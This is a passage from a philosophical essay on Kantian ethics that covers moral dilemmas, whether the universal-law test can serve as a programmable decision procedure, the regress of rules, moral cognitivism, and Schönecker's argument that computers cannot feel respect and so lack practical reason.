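Hill can grant much of what Hay wants to say about the waitress. The customer wrongs her, and so perhaps does an employer who makes her put up with him. She has good reason to hate what she had to do. If her children saw it, she may want to explain it to them. But Hill denies that she did wrong, since he thinks a conscientious person always has a permissible option. In tragic cases such as Sophie's, he thinks guilt about the choice is inappropriate, but that the person should feel especially bad about those she harmed and regret her part in the harm.

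This reply also has a moral advantage, since telling a woman in a double bind that she does wrong whatever she does seems to add to her burden. In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (2017), an interview on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Tessman says that impossible requirements make moral life extremely difficult but not extremely demanding in a way that guides action. So she isn't telling the waitress to try harder, but the waitress may mind being accused of wrongdoing more than she would mind the extra work.

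The seriousness of the accusation depends on what "wrong" means. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* reserves the word for conduct that warrants blame or guilt. If Hay means that, she has to say the waitress deserves blame for a trap other people built. If she means only that the waitress does not meet a requirement, she and Hill disagree about much less, although Hill would still say the requirement had lapsed.

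Hill's view does leave something out. If everyone always has a permissible option, oppression can make people poor, frightened and ashamed, but it can never force them to do wrong. Someone who accepts dilemmas can count being forced to do so as a further injury. Some prisoners in the camps survived by doing things to other prisoners that they later described as wrong, not merely regrettable. Their testimony doesn't prove that they had no innocent option, just as Bill's guilt doesn't prove that he was at fault, but it is harder to tell them that they were mistaken than to tell Bill.

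### What a procedure would have to return

On the usual reading of Kant, a procedure must find at least one permitted option in every case. If a program marks all of Sophie's options as forbidden, someone has made a mistake in the rules or in the description of the case. This gives programmers a useful check, although it doesn't show where the mistake is.

On Donagan's view, the program needs information about what each landlord did earlier. It would have to classify both ways of handing over the keys as wrong for the dishonest landlord, but one of them as permissible for the unlucky landlord. The dishonest landlord still has to act, so the program would also need to identify the lesser wrong. On Hill's view, the dishonest landlord's guilt doesn't remove his permissible options, but the program needs rules for people who have already broken a rule. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty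 imperatives, and an example is "If you have promised the flat twice, compensate the family that doesn't get it."

Because of Hill's gaps, the program needs a third answer besides "permitted" and "forbidden". If it permitted whatever it couldn't show to be forbidden, it would turn a gap in the theory into a moral permission, since failing to find a prohibition doesn't show that there is none. Hill's assurance that a conscientious person has a permissible option doesn't fix this, because it doesn't identify the option. Sophie could choose a child by tossing a coin, but she still wouldn't know whether she was permitted to go by the result.

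Tessman would want two outputs, guidance and an assessment of the act, because she accepts advice about the best available option but holds that someone who takes it has still failed. Hill's theory would also need a second output, to record what the person should regret or repair. The two programs might recommend the same act and the same compensation, and differ only in whether the apology admits a wrong, which people who receive apologies often care about a great deal.

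Tessman also has a more basic objection to settling such cases by calculation. She thinks people must not even consider doing some things, and she cites Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save either his wife or a stranger and stops to ask whether morality permits him to put his wife first. Williams says that he has "one thought too many". If the same is true of Sophie's choice between her children, it is already wrong for a procedure to weigh one child against the other, even if it concludes that she may save either.

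## Whether the universal-law test is a decision procedure

A program can report a gap or a regret only if it can also reach ordinary verdicts. Kant's best-known method for reaching them is the universal-law test. The test is a decision procedure only if its steps leave nothing to the user's discretion. The false promise is the best example to start with because it suits the test best.

### Running the test on a false promise

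The borrower's false promise comes from Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. John Rawls gave the clearest step-by-step version of Kant's reasoning about it in his lectures on moral philosophy, published in 2000. In his version, the borrower goes through four steps:

1. She states her maxim: "When I am short of money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get cash."
2. She rewrites it as a rule for everyone: "Everyone who is short of money is to make a false promise, in order to get cash."
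3. She rewrites the rule as a law of nature, as if people did this by instinct: "Everyone who is short of money always makes a false promise, in order to get cash."
4. She adds this law to the existing laws of nature and works out what the world would be like once its effects had settled down.

She then asks whether she could act on her maxim in that world. If she couldn't, the maxim involves what Kant's readers call a contradiction in conception. If she could, she asks whether she can also will that such a world exist, with herself in it. If she can't, the maxim involves a contradiction in the will.

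The borrower's maxim of making a false promise to get money already fails because it can't be conceived as a universal law without contradiction. If everyone acted on it, lenders would not believe such promises, and Kant says they would laugh at hers "as vain pretense". She doesn't need to look for a contradiction in the will, which marks a maxim that violates only a wide duty.

Kant uses the contradiction in the will to reject maxims such as indifference. He describes a prosperous man who intends neither to harm other people nor to help them. The human race could survive if everyone lived like this, and Kant thinks it would even do better than it does now, when people talk warmly about kindness and cheat each other. But the man can't will such a world, because he may someday need help and would have deprived himself of any hope of it.

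This argument seems to miss the "lone wolf", who would rather go without help than give any. Vaccarino Bremner (2023), in *Critical discussion of recent work in Kantian ethics*, reports Mark Timmons's reply that everyone wants to be happy and nobody is fully self-sufficient, so even the lone wolf must will that others help him. She doubts that happiness can support this argument, because Kant thinks people rarely know what will make them happy.

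Rawls noticed the opposite problem. A law of mutual aid will sometimes require a person to help when she would rather not, so if any conflict with what she might want counted as a contradiction, mutual aid would fail the test along with indifference. Rawls therefore has her judge the imagined world by true human needs, without knowing her place in it. This gives the right answer, but someone still has to decide which needs are true ones, and the four steps don't help with that. Rawls warned against treating his procedure as an algorithm for producing correct judgments.

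### Logical and practical contradictions

It is also unclear what counts as a contradiction. *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (Korsgaard, 1985) compares several readings. On the logical reading, universal false promising would destroy the practice of promising, so a borrower who promises falsely is trying to imagine a world where everyone makes a kind of promise that no longer exists. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends and also applies to the murderer at the door, a false promise would no longer get the borrower money if everyone in need of money made one.

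Korsgaard's main argument for the practical reading comes from Kant's account of means and ends. Kant holds that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means to it, insofar as she is rational. The borrower wills to get cash by making a promise, but also wills a world in which promising doesn't work as a means of getting it. So she contradicts herself in a sense of "contradiction" that Kant uses elsewhere.

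The practical reading also explains how the two contradictions are related, since in both the universal law defeats a purpose. In a contradiction in conception this is the purpose in the maxim, and in a contradiction in the will it is a purpose that every rational will has. Korsgaard suggests that one such purpose is being able to pursue one's ends effectively. Richard McCarty's *About the Groundwork* gives the agent's own happiness instead, which is closer to Timmons's reply about the lone wolf.

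The logical and practical readings lead to the same verdict on the false promise but can differ over violence. Paul Dietrichson imagined a mother whose maxim is to kill any of her babies that weigh less than six pounds. Korsgaard objects that this is not a proper maxim because it doesn't include a reason, so she changes it to killing children who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep. Promising is a practice that can die out through abuse, but killing depends only on the laws of nature and remains possible however many people do it. The mother's maxim therefore passes the test on the logical reading.

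Dietrichson thought the maxim would still fail through a contradiction in the will. Korsgaard replied that this would wrongly group the duty not to kill a child with duties that leave room for choice or that the law can't enforce.

The practical reading does better with some kinds of violence. Suppose a man who is second in line for a job considers murdering the favourite. He wants to hold the job, not just to be offered it, and if everyone got jobs this way he would be the next victim. Korsgaard's general point is that wanting something includes wanting to be secure in having it, and universal violence would destroy that security. But she admits that this doesn't help with someone who kills out of hatred or revenge and wants nothing beyond the death. It doesn't obviously help with the mother either, who could still get her sleep if every exhausted parent did the same. Korsgaard says the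 humanity formula deals with killing for revenge or hatred without difficulty, but this means relying on a different test from the universal-law one.

Suicide, one of Kant's own four examples, is also a problem for the test. Kant argues that self-love exists to further life, so a nature in which self-love led people to end their lives would contradict itself. This argument depends on self-love having a purpose, but Korsgaard points out that a person who wants to die needn't share that purpose. Universal suicide among the miserable wouldn't prevent him from escaping his misery, so his maxim passes on the practical reading.

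Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, locates the contradiction between willing a maxim and willing it as a universal law. Kant requires a person to be able to will both *at the same time*, a phrase Kleingeld thinks most readers neglect. On her reading, the borrower wills that she herself get money by a false promise and also wills a law under which nobody can. She wills something and its opposite, which is a contradiction in the ordinary sense. This reading fits Kant's wording better than Korsgaard's does, since he says that the will contradicts *itself*. But the borrower still has to predict how lenders would react, so Kleingeld's reading doesn't make the test easier to apply.

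### The description of the maxim

All of these readings take the maxim as given. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that the test is useless without some way to decide how to describe an action. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, illustrates this with Anscombe's example of a man who pumps poisoned water into a house full of Nazis. He can be accurately described as moving his arm, operating a pump, topping up the water supply or poisoning the people inside. If the action is described as moving his arm, it passes the test, because everyone can move their arms. Vaccarino Bremner says that the maxim of poisoning the people in the house fails, although what Korsgaard says about killing makes even this doubtful.

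A Kantian can partly answer this by pointing out that a maxim includes the agent's purpose, and the man is not pumping just to move his arm. But he can sincerely state his purpose in more or less detail. He wants to kill these particular men, to kill the leaders of a murderous government, and to shorten a war, and he could honestly give any of these as his reason.

Because the amount of detail in a maxim is left open, wicked maxims can pass the test if they are narrow enough. These cases are called false positives. In one of Wood's examples, a man decides to make a lying promise to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft on Tuesday 21 August. If his maxim became a universal law, it would produce a few lies to one person on one day. Other lenders would notice nothing, and promises would still work. So he could apparently get his money in the imagined world, even though he is doing just what the borrower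 did.

One standard repair is to remove from the maxim any detail that plays no part in the man's reasoning. If he would have lied to Flitcraft's neighbour on Wednesday, neither the name nor the date belongs in his maxim, and without them the maxim fails the test. The other is to assume that everyone in the imagined world knows the law. Flitcraft then knows it too, and will be on his guard on 21 August.

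A similar answer applies to Paul Guyer's example of a red-haired bank robber, Ignatz MacGillicuddy, who includes his own name and hair colour in his maxim. The circumstances in a maxim are meant to specify when a person will act. He is always Ignatz MacGillicuddy, so including his name doesn't help specify when he will rob a bank.

These repairs don't work against someone who sincerely has a narrow policy. A swindler might borrow only from people with severe memory loss, because they will forget the loan. The memory loss is the reason his plan works, so it has to stay in the maxim. If every swindler did the same, the victims would still forget, even if someone had told them about the practice that morning. A Kantian could predict that families or courts would take charge of such people's money until the trick stopped working, but the swindle would be just as wrong if nobody stepped in.

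The test also gives false negatives, where a harmless maxim fails. A man plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because his neighbours are at church and the courts are empty. If everyone who wanted an empty court came then, no court would be empty. His plan works only because most people do something else, which is what makes the borrower's plan wrong on the practical reading.

The usual repair is to state the tennis player's maxim more generally, as "I will play when the courts are likely to be free". Everyone can act on that, since players would spread out over the week, and it is a fairer account of what he wants. But the borrower could also restate her maxim more generally, as getting money in whatever way lenders will accept. We accept his restatement, which leaves out the hour, and reject hers, which leaves out the lie, because we already think that lying matters morally and the hour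 doesn't.

O'Neill's example of a toy collector requires a different fix. The collector's maxim is to buy clockwork trains and never sell them. The maxim fails the test because nobody could buy a train if nobody ever sold one. One solution is to test the two parts separately. Everyone can buy trains, and everyone can refrain from selling them, so the collector's conduct is permissible.

Splitting a maxim is risky, though, because a man who doesn't repay a loan could split his too. He could treat accepting the loan and keeping his money on Friday, when the loan is due, as separate maxims, and everyone can act on each of those. Ruling this out requires saying that accepting the loan commits him to paying on Friday, whereas buying a train doesn't commit the collector to selling it. That is correct, but it is a judgment about obligations, which the test was supposed to produce rather than depend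 on.

### Hegel's charge of emptiness

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel thought the test had no content of its own. He discussed Kant's example of a man thinking of keeping money that someone deposited with him. If everyone kept such deposits, there would soon be no deposits. Hegel asked what was contradictory about that. In his *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he wrote that a contradiction "must be a contradiction with something". Universal theft contradicts the institution of property, for example, but that counts against theft only if there ought to be property, which Kant hasn't shown. Kleingeld notes that G. A. Tittel had already made a similar complaint by 1786, a year after the *Groundwork* appeared.

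Korsgaard answers that Hegel overlooks the man's own plan. The man intends to profit from a deposit, so he wants the system of deposits to exist, but he also wills a law that would abolish it. This conflict arises whether or not deposits are a good thing.

The British philosopher F. H. Bradley, who took up Hegel's criticisms, made the opposite complaint, that the test excludes too much. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so charity would seem to contradict itself. This objection is easier to answer, because the purpose of charity is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty achieves that purpose.

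Korsgaard's reply to Hegel works against people who exploit an institution they rely on, but not against someone who wants to get rid of it. Suppose a woman takes goods from shops because she thinks nobody should own anything. If everyone did the same, property might well disappear, which is what she wants. Her maxim passes the test on the practical reading, and Hegel's question of why there should be property at all remains open. Kant does argue for property in his philosophy of law, on the grounds that people need secure possession of things to use them. So the universal-law test isn't empty, but it rules out theft only by people who want to keep what they take.

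### Herman's rules of moral salience

Herman's rules of moral salience determine what belongs in a maxim before the test begins. Someone who has learned that deceiving people needs a justification can't think of a false promise as "saying some words to a banker". She includes the deception in her maxim because she recognises it as the part of the act that might be wrong. The rules also explain why the tennis player and the borrower are treated differently, since people with an ordinary upbringing know that lying matters morally and the hour of a tennis game doesn't.

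Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher who denies that morality depends on general principles, gives a series of cases that show how much such rules would have to cover. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence. It is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. Each new fact reverses the verdict, and the test provides no way to tell when a person has enough facts. On Herman's account, she knows to ask about guilt and punishment because she has learned that they matter. But if her training left out a relevant feature, she will never put it into a maxim, so applying the test won't reveal the omission.

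Herman allows that these rules vary with culture and education, so she needs to explain what makes some of them better than others. She connects them to what Kant calls the fact of reason, our awareness that the moral law binds us. She thinks this awareness makes us attend to ourselves and others as moral agents. Vaccarino Bremner objects that the passage Herman relies on leads directly to the universal-law formula, so it gives no independent support to rules that must be in place before anyone can apply that formula.

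O'Neill avoids the problem by separating perception from decision and counting only decision as practical judgment. A teacher who notices bullying has made an observation, but she still has to decide whether to intervene. This separation seems too sharp because, as Vaccarino Bremner replies, a teacher who sees the scene as bullying rather than teasing already has a strong indication of what to do.

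Vaccarino Bremner's own proposal draws on what Kant calls reflective judgment, the ability to find a general concept for a particular case when no existing concept fits. A person can use this ability to revise her maxims when she meets something they don't cover. This improves on Herman's account because it gives someone with a bad upbringing a way to correct what she learned from it. But it makes the test less like a decision procedure, since people use reflective judgment when they have no rule to apply. A program would have to get information about what matters from outside the test, such as from a programmer's list or a language model.

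### Wood's case for a smaller role

Wood thinks readers have expected too much of the universal-law formula. In a long note to his translation of Kant, he argues that the formula can disqualify particular maxims but, with one exception, can't establish general duties. For example, the test rejects the maxim of making a false promise to get a loan, but that doesn't show that all false promises are wrong, because people make them on other maxims. A son might falsely promise his dying father that he will keep the family farm, to spare him grief. To derive a duty never to make false promises, a Kantian would have to show that every maxim on which someone might make one fails the test.

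Wood's exception is the duty to help others, which he thinks the formula can support because everyone wants to be happy and wants other people's help in becoming so. To support his case, he counts sixteen ethical duties in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant worked out his system. Kant bases only the duty to help others on anything like the universal-law formula and derives the other fifteen from the humanity formula. Kant even says it is neither possible nor necessary to prove that people should keep their promises. Wood concludes that when Kant speaks of deriving all duties from the categorical imperative, he may well mean all of its formulas together.

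Other philosophers are more sceptical still. Piper (2012) argues in *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered* that Kant's own theory of reason undermines his hope of deriving particular duties from a universal law. Herman doubts that even the humanity formula would be enough to derive them. In *The Moral Habitat*, as Vaccarino Bremner reports, she calls existing attempts to derive duties "ad hoc, riddled with cherrypicking strategies", because they rely on the results their proponents want. Timmons, by contrast, thinks Kant can derive a whole system of duties, but he relies heavily on the humanity formula to do it. Even if he succeeds, a programmer couldn't get the system from the universal-law test alone.

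The test can still help us notice when we are making an exception for ourselves. Kant observes that when we break a duty, we don't will that our maxim become a law. We want the opposite to remain the law and make an exception for ourselves, "even only for this once", for the sake of some inclination. Korsgaard thinks the test works best against selfishness and the temptation to take advantage of others. A person who knows what promises are for, and is tempted to break one, can learn a good deal by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Checking a plan she already suspects is wrong demands much less of the test than sorting every possible plan into permitted and forbidden.

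### Judgment and the regress of rules

Even if someone solved all these problems and produced a correct and complete list of duties, people would still have to apply it, and Kant argues that they could not do so by rules alone (*Critique of Pure Reason*, A133/B172). A rule is general, so a person has to tell whether a particular case falls under it. If she used a second rule to decide this, she would have to tell whether that rule applied, and a third rule would raise the same problem. At some point she has to recognise that a rule applies without consulting another one. That takes the power of judgment, which Kant calls "a special talent that cannot be taught but only practiced".

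Kant is talking about knowledge in general here, and he mentions doctors and lawyers who know the theory of their subject but can't apply it. Dunn's *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who understands what typhoid is but fails to recognise it in a patient. Dunn's *Kant on Moral Feeling and Practical Judgment* extends the argument to morality, arguing that if rules for applying rules can't go on without end, neither can principles for applying principles. Kant writes similarly in the *Groundwork* that moral laws require a power of judgment "sharpened through experience".

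Dunn distinguishes kinds of action, such as lying or helping, from the particular act a person performs at a particular time. A person can know by reason that lying is wrong and that she should help people, but not which particular act to perform. This is obvious for wide duties, but Dunn thinks it holds for narrow ones too. If a friend asks a woman what she thinks of his terrible novel, she may be certain that she must not lie and still have to find something honest to say.

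In his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, Schönecker decides not to use the regress argument to show that computers can't have judgment if they have only rules and data. He asks what a judgment is based on if not a rule. It can't be chance, because a computer can choose at random too. If it is intuition, in the psychologist's sense of a quick, confident verdict with unconscious origins, it may come from rapidly weighing considerations, and that weighing could follow rules the person is unaware of. Schönecker rests his own case against artificial practical reason on the feeling of respect instead.

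His doubt seems justified. Kant's argument shows that nobody can apply a rule by consulting further rules forever, but it doesn't show that no machine could have whatever ends the regress. The regress ends in a pocket calculator just as it does in the doctor, because the calculator's circuits are built to add seven and five without further instructions for applying the rules of addition.

But ending the regress is much easier than ending it correctly, since the doctor who misses a case of typhoid has also stopped consulting rules. Kant thought that people improve their judgment through practice with examples, and the regress argument doesn't rule out a machine that does the same. It does rule out written instructions so complete that someone with no judgment could follow them, which is what a programmer who wants to reduce Kant's ethics to explicit rules is trying to write.

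## Whether moral judgment is knowledge, and whether it needs feeling

Cognitivists think a moral mistake is like a doctor's missing a case of typhoid, in that there was something to know and the person did not know it.

Expressivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard hold that moral judgments express attitudes or plans, but they still call "Murder is wrong" true, because on their account calling it true adds little to condemning murder. Since even expressivists accept that moral judgments can be true, Elizondo (2013), in *Reason in its Practical Application*, defines cognitivism more strictly, as the view that a moral judgment describes something. On this view, to judge that murder is wrong is to attribute wrongness to murder, and the judgment is true only if murder has that property. Elizondo thinks Kant was a cognitivist in this sense.

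### How a command can rest on a truth

Moral judgment could be knowledge even though Kant's supreme principle is an imperative. Imperatives are neither true nor false, so "That's false" makes no sense as a reply to "Shut the door". But a command can rest on a judgment that is true or false. When a doctor says "Take two of these a day", she relies on the judgment that the tablets will help, and her patient can ask whether they will.

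In the *Groundwork*, Kant similarly explains moral imperatives as expressing how a law of reason relates to a will that does not always follow it. A holy being is perfectly rational and makes no false promises, so the law just describes what it does. The borrower is tempted to make one, so for her the same law takes the form "You ought not to". Her imperative therefore rests on a claim about what reason requires, and that claim can be true or false.

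In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant distinguishes theoretical cognition, which is of what exists, from practical cognition, which is of what ought to exist. "Cognition", the usual translation of *Erkenntnis*, covers more than knowledge, since Kant allows that a cognition can be false. So even if Kant was a cognitivist, a person's moral judgments might still often be mistaken. For moral judgments to be knowledge, people must also be able to get them right and have good grounds for them.

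Many philosophers doubt that a description could be practical. A person can believe that it is raining and do nothing, but a moral judgment is supposed to bear directly on what she does. Elizondo answers with Kant's account of the mind, which assigns different functions to cognition and desire. If a man sees a flower in his garden and wants to give it to the woman he loves, his perception is supposed to fit the flower, and his desire is supposed to change the world so that she has it.

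Desires have causes. A mouse sees a piece of cheese, the sight gives it pleasure, and the pleasure makes it want to eat. Kant thinks that in rational beings a thought can cause a desire, as pleasure does in the mouse. Suppose a shopkeeper works out that she has overcharged a customer, judges that she ought to return the money, and for that reason wants to return it. Her judgment is a cognition because it is supposed to be accurate, and it is practical because it produces a desire, so a judgment can be both. The example leaves open whether human beings can get from the judgment to the desire without any feeling in between.

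Like Elizondo, Stephen Engstrom reads Kant as a cognitivist, and he defends this reading at length in *The Form of Practical Knowledge*. Earlier interpreters such as H. J. Paton and Alan Donagan also placed Kant in a tradition of moral knowledge that goes back to Plato and Aristotle.

### What would make a moral judgment true

Christine Korsgaard thinks this kind of reading turns ethics into a theoretical subject. As Elizondo reports, she holds that the point of ethics is to solve practical problems, not to describe reality, and she has written that expressivism is true in its way. Gibbard counts her as an expressivist, but she would probably reject the label because she thinks the contrast between describing and prescribing leaves out her own position, constructivism.

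Constructivists hold that moral truths result from correct practical reasoning and do not exist apart from it. Realists hold that correct reasoning discovers truths that already exist. They would disagree about whether the borrower's promise is wrong because it fails Kant's test, or fails the test because it is wrong. *Kant and Contemporary Moral Philosophy* reports that Korsgaard describes the difference as one between two kinds of realism. She rejects "substantial" realism as dogmatic and defends "procedural" realism, on which moral questions have right answers because there are right ways of answering them.

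Realists and constructivists can both quote Kant. Realists point out that he calls persons ends in themselves with an absolute worth, which sounds like a fact about persons and not the output of a procedure. Constructivists point to his claim that a rational will gives itself the moral law. They argue that if the law came from a fact outside the will, a person would need a further reason to care about that fact. Rauscher, in *Naturalism and Realism in Kant’s Ethics*, calls Kant a moral idealist, but finds him hesitating between a complete idealism and one that leaves room for an "empirical moral realism". On the second view, roughly, moral facts depend on reason but are real for anyone who acts, much as Kant thought space depends on the mind but is real for anyone who perceives.

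The dispute between realists and constructivists makes no difference to the borrower's case, since neither side thinks her own opinion could make her promise permissible. It matters more in the case of the swindler who borrows only from people with severe memory loss, because his maxim passes the universal-law test. A realist can say that the swindle is wrong and the test fails to rule it out. A constructivist can't say that the correct procedure permits something wrong, so she has to say that the universal-law test, as stated, is not yet the correct procedure. But she needs some way to know that, and the obvious one is to point out that the swindle is plainly wrong. In practice, both would correct a program by comparing its verdicts with moral judgments they already trust.

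The British philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) kept much of Kant's method but rejected cognitivism. He held that moral judgments are prescriptions, closer to commands than to descriptions, and that they are universalizable, meaning that anyone who says a person ought to do something must say the same about everyone in a relevantly similar position. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare imagines a creditor who is considering having his debtor imprisoned. The creditor himself owes money to a third man, who could do the same to him. If the creditor says that he ought to have his debtor imprisoned, he must accept that the third man ought to have *him* imprisoned. He can't sincerely accept that, because he doesn't want to go to prison.

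Hare can use this argument to show the creditor that he is being inconsistent, without assuming that he has overlooked a moral fact. But the argument depends on what the creditor wants, and Hare admitted that it fails against a fanatic, such as a Nazi who would sincerely want to be killed if he turned out to be Jewish. A cognitivist can say that the fanatic believes something false. Hare could oppose him and point out facts he had ignored, but if the fanatic knew all the facts and remained consistent, Hare could not accuse him of a mistake. So a programmer could build a universalization test without the knowledge thesis, but she would have to supply people's preferences as data, and she could no longer be sure that a repugnant verdict was an error.

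### Timmermann's complaint

Timmermann thinks Kant's readers greatly overstate the role of cognition. Vaccarino Bremner reports that in *Kant's Will at the Crossroads* (2022) he argues against the common view that people act badly because they reason badly, through ignorance or miscalculation. He argues that practical reason, for Kant, is a matter of willing, and that Kant never speaks of "acting on a reason". In Timmermann's account, the scoundrel knows that what he is doing is wicked and does it anyway.

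On this reading, it is easy to know what morality requires but hard to do it, while prudence is the reverse. A woman deciding whether to leave her job for a better-paid one in another city can't be sure which will make her happier, but she knows that she must not lie on her application. Timmermann says that working out the means to an end is theoretical reasoning, even when morality requires the end. Someone who gives a friend a bottle of whisky without realising that the friend is a recovering alcoholic has made a factual mistake, not a moral one.

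Barbara Herman takes almost the opposite view in *The Moral Habitat*. She thinks people have to find out what their duties are, and that this takes knowledge of institutions and of how duties fit together. If a city has failed to provide housing, a resident who wants to help homeless people may have to work out whether to take someone in or campaign for a change of policy. Vaccarino Bremner suggests a compromise. She agrees with Timmermann that such reasoning is theoretical, but thinks it becomes a distinct kind of theoretical reasoning when a moral end guides it.

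Timmermann's complaint is about why people do wrong, and on that question it is a useful corrective, since the borrower does not need a better argument against false promises. It does not make Kant a non-cognitivist, because a scoundrel who knows that his act is wicked has moral knowledge. But Timmermann exaggerates how easy such knowledge is. It may be easy when someone is tempted to cheat and much harder when she is trying to do right by two people at once. The man who came across an injured cyclist on his way to keep a promise had to decide which of two grounds was stronger, and Timmermann's own account of grounds gave him no rule for deciding.

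### The fact of reason

Even if the borrower agrees that her maxim fails the universal-law test, she can still ask why she should care. In the *Groundwork*, Kant tried to answer by arguing that rational beings must think of themselves as free, and that a free will is subject to the moral law. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he wrote that no such deduction could prove the law's validity, but that the law is "firmly established of itself". He called our consciousness of it a "fact of reason". Schönecker, in *Why there is no fact of reason in the Groundwork*, takes this to be a new justification of morality that replaces the earlier one.

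Kant's example is again the man who faces death unless he gives false testimony. The man is aware that he ought to refuse, without inferring this from anything else.

*Kant's Two Facts of Reason* argues that Kant uses the phrase "fact of reason" for two different things. One is that people treat the moral law as the highest authority when they deliberate, and the other is that they are aware of its content. Either can be true of a person without the other. A philosophy student may be able to state all of Kant's formulas but give them no weight when she wants something, and a child may be sure that she has to do the right thing without knowing what that is.

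A sceptic can object, largely correctly, that Kant stops arguing just where he needs an argument. Someone who honestly reports no awareness of the moral law has little reason to change her mind. Kant replies that any proof would have to derive the law from something else, such as a desire or a fact about nature, and the law would then hold only for people who shared the desire, or only while nature stayed as it is. If he is right, morality has to start from something a person is immediately aware of. The remaining question is whether she is aware of it by reason or by feeling.

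### Respect and what it does

*Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* (Ware, 2014) traces how Kant's view of what feeling has to do with morality changed over the years it took him to settle it. In an essay written in 1762, Kant left open whether the first principles of morality come from feeling or cognition, and praised Francis Hutcheson, who based morality on a moral sense. By 1770 he had decided that these principles come from the pure understanding. But he still had to explain how a judgment of the understanding could move anyone to act. He told his students that nobody would ever comprehend this, and that comprehending it would amount to finding "the philosopher's stone".

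Kant's eventual answer was respect, a feeling that comes from reason. Respect is partly painful, because the moral law limits self-love, our ordinary concern for our own wants, and humiliates self-conceit, the tendency to treat those wants as if they had the authority of law. Respect is also uplifting, because the person realises that the law comes from her own reason.

Ware explains why the pain of self-restraint alone could not be a moral motive. A driver who enjoys speeding is annoyed when he sees a police car and has to slow down. But he decided to slow down before he felt annoyed, so his annoyance can't explain the decision. Respect has to be more than this kind of pain if it is to move people to do their duty.

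Ware finds the missing element in Kant's example of a confession. A man has wronged someone, and only he knows it. His vanity and his dislike of the other man make him reluctant to confess. When he does confess, he is humbled, because he had given his vanity more weight than it deserved. But he also discovers that he can act against it, and that the demand to confess came from himself. His awareness of himself as a rational being makes him feel both small and capable, and on Ware's reading the feeling of being capable motivates him.

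Philosophers disagree about whether the feeling helps move a person to act. Andrews Reath holds that recognising the law's authority is enough and that the feeling is only a side effect, while Richard McCarty thinks the feeling itself has to act as a force against the person's inclinations. Ware agrees with McCarty that recognition is not enough but rejects his picture of competing forces, because it describes the conflict from outside and ignores how the person experiences it. Kant's texts support Ware and McCarty's view that recognition is not enough. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he says that the law produces a feeling "conducive to the influence of the law upon the will", which would be a strange description of a mere side effect.

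Near the beginning of the Doctrine of Virtue (6:399–403), Kant names four predispositions that make people receptive to duty:

- Moral feeling is the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure on noticing that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty. Someone who entirely lacked it, Kant says, would be morally dead.
- Conscience holds a person's duty up to her and acquits or condemns her. Kant thinks she can be mistaken about whether an act is a duty, but not about whether she has compared her act with what she takes her duty to be.
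- Love of human beings is harder to pin down, since Kant also says that a duty to feel love would be absurd. Schönecker, Cotter and colleagues, in *Kant über Menschenliebe als moralische Gemütsanlage*, argue that he means neither benevolence nor a general inclination to help. In his work on artificial reason, Schönecker identifies it with what Kant calls *amor complacentiae*, a love that consists in taking delight in people.
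- Self-respect is the respect that the law within a person forces her to have for herself. Without it, Kant thinks, she could not conceive of having any duties to herself.

Kant says that nobody has a duty to acquire these predispositions, because a person who lacked them could not make sense of having a duty. They are therefore more than useful aids to good conduct. But conscience, one of the predispositions, is hard to class as a feeling, because Kant describes it as practical reason at work. So the list does not show that receptiveness to duty consists only in feeling.

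### Schönecker's argument that computers cannot grasp a duty

The philosopher Edmund Husserl accused Kant of an "almost absurd rationalism" that left no room for feeling. In his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's volume, Schönecker replies that Kant was really a moral intuitionist, who thought that we know through a feeling that the moral law binds us. He builds an argument about computers on this reading:

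1. Reason tells a person what her duties are, by some kind of universalization.
2. She knows that they bind her through the feeling of respect.
3. So a being that cannot feel respect cannot understand a categorical imperative as binding.
4. To have a feeling is to have an experience, and there is something it is like to have it.
5. There is nothing it is like to be a computer, so computers have no feelings.
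6. Therefore computers cannot understand a categorical imperative, and they have no practical reason.

Schönecker bases his case on feeling rather than thought because he suspects that a machine might think without being a subject. Thinking may require only something that combines pieces of information, which a control unit could do, but a pain can't exist unless someone feels it.

The first step grants much of the programmer's case, since it lets reason determine what our duties are. It is doubtful that universalization can determine them, for reasons unrelated to feeling. Those doubts don't undermine the argument about computers, because it depends on how people know that duties bind them, not on how they find out what their duties are.

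#### Whether people know the law through respect

Schönecker's best evidence for the second step is a footnote in the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that what he immediately recognises as a law for himself, he recognises "with respect". But "with" is ambiguous. A person may read a letter with her glasses, which let her see it, or with dismay, which is her reaction to it. In the same footnote, Kant calls respect the effect of the law on the subject, which suggests that respect is more like the dismay.

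Schönecker also argues from the nature of imperatives. The law is a command only for beings who may not want to follow it, and they experience its constraint as respect. This explains well why holy beings feel no respect, but people can know that they are under a constraint without feeling it. A woman with severe depression may know that she ought to ring her mother on her birthday, and that her mood is no excuse, yet feel nothing about it. Schönecker could answer that she remembers how duties used to feel, but then she still knows now, without the feeling, that this duty binds her.

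*Why Kant Is Not a Moral Intuitionist* (2017) disputes the second step. It accepts that respect makes us feel the law's obligatory character, but denies that this feeling is how we know the law is valid. It argues that we know the law through reason, and that we feel respect when this knowledge limits and humbles our inclinations.

Ware (2015), in *Accessing the Moral Law through Feeling*, reaches a similar conclusion in a reply to Jeanine Grenberg, whose reading of Kant resembles Schönecker's. Grenberg argues that the fact of reason forces itself on us, that we can receive what forces itself on us only through our senses or feelings, and that we must therefore feel the fact of reason. Ware objects to the middle step. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant asks his readers to take their concept of an object and remove everything that experience has taught them about it. He says they can't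 remove the thought that it is a substance or depends on one. The concept of substance also "forces itself" on them, but it would be odd to say that they feel it.

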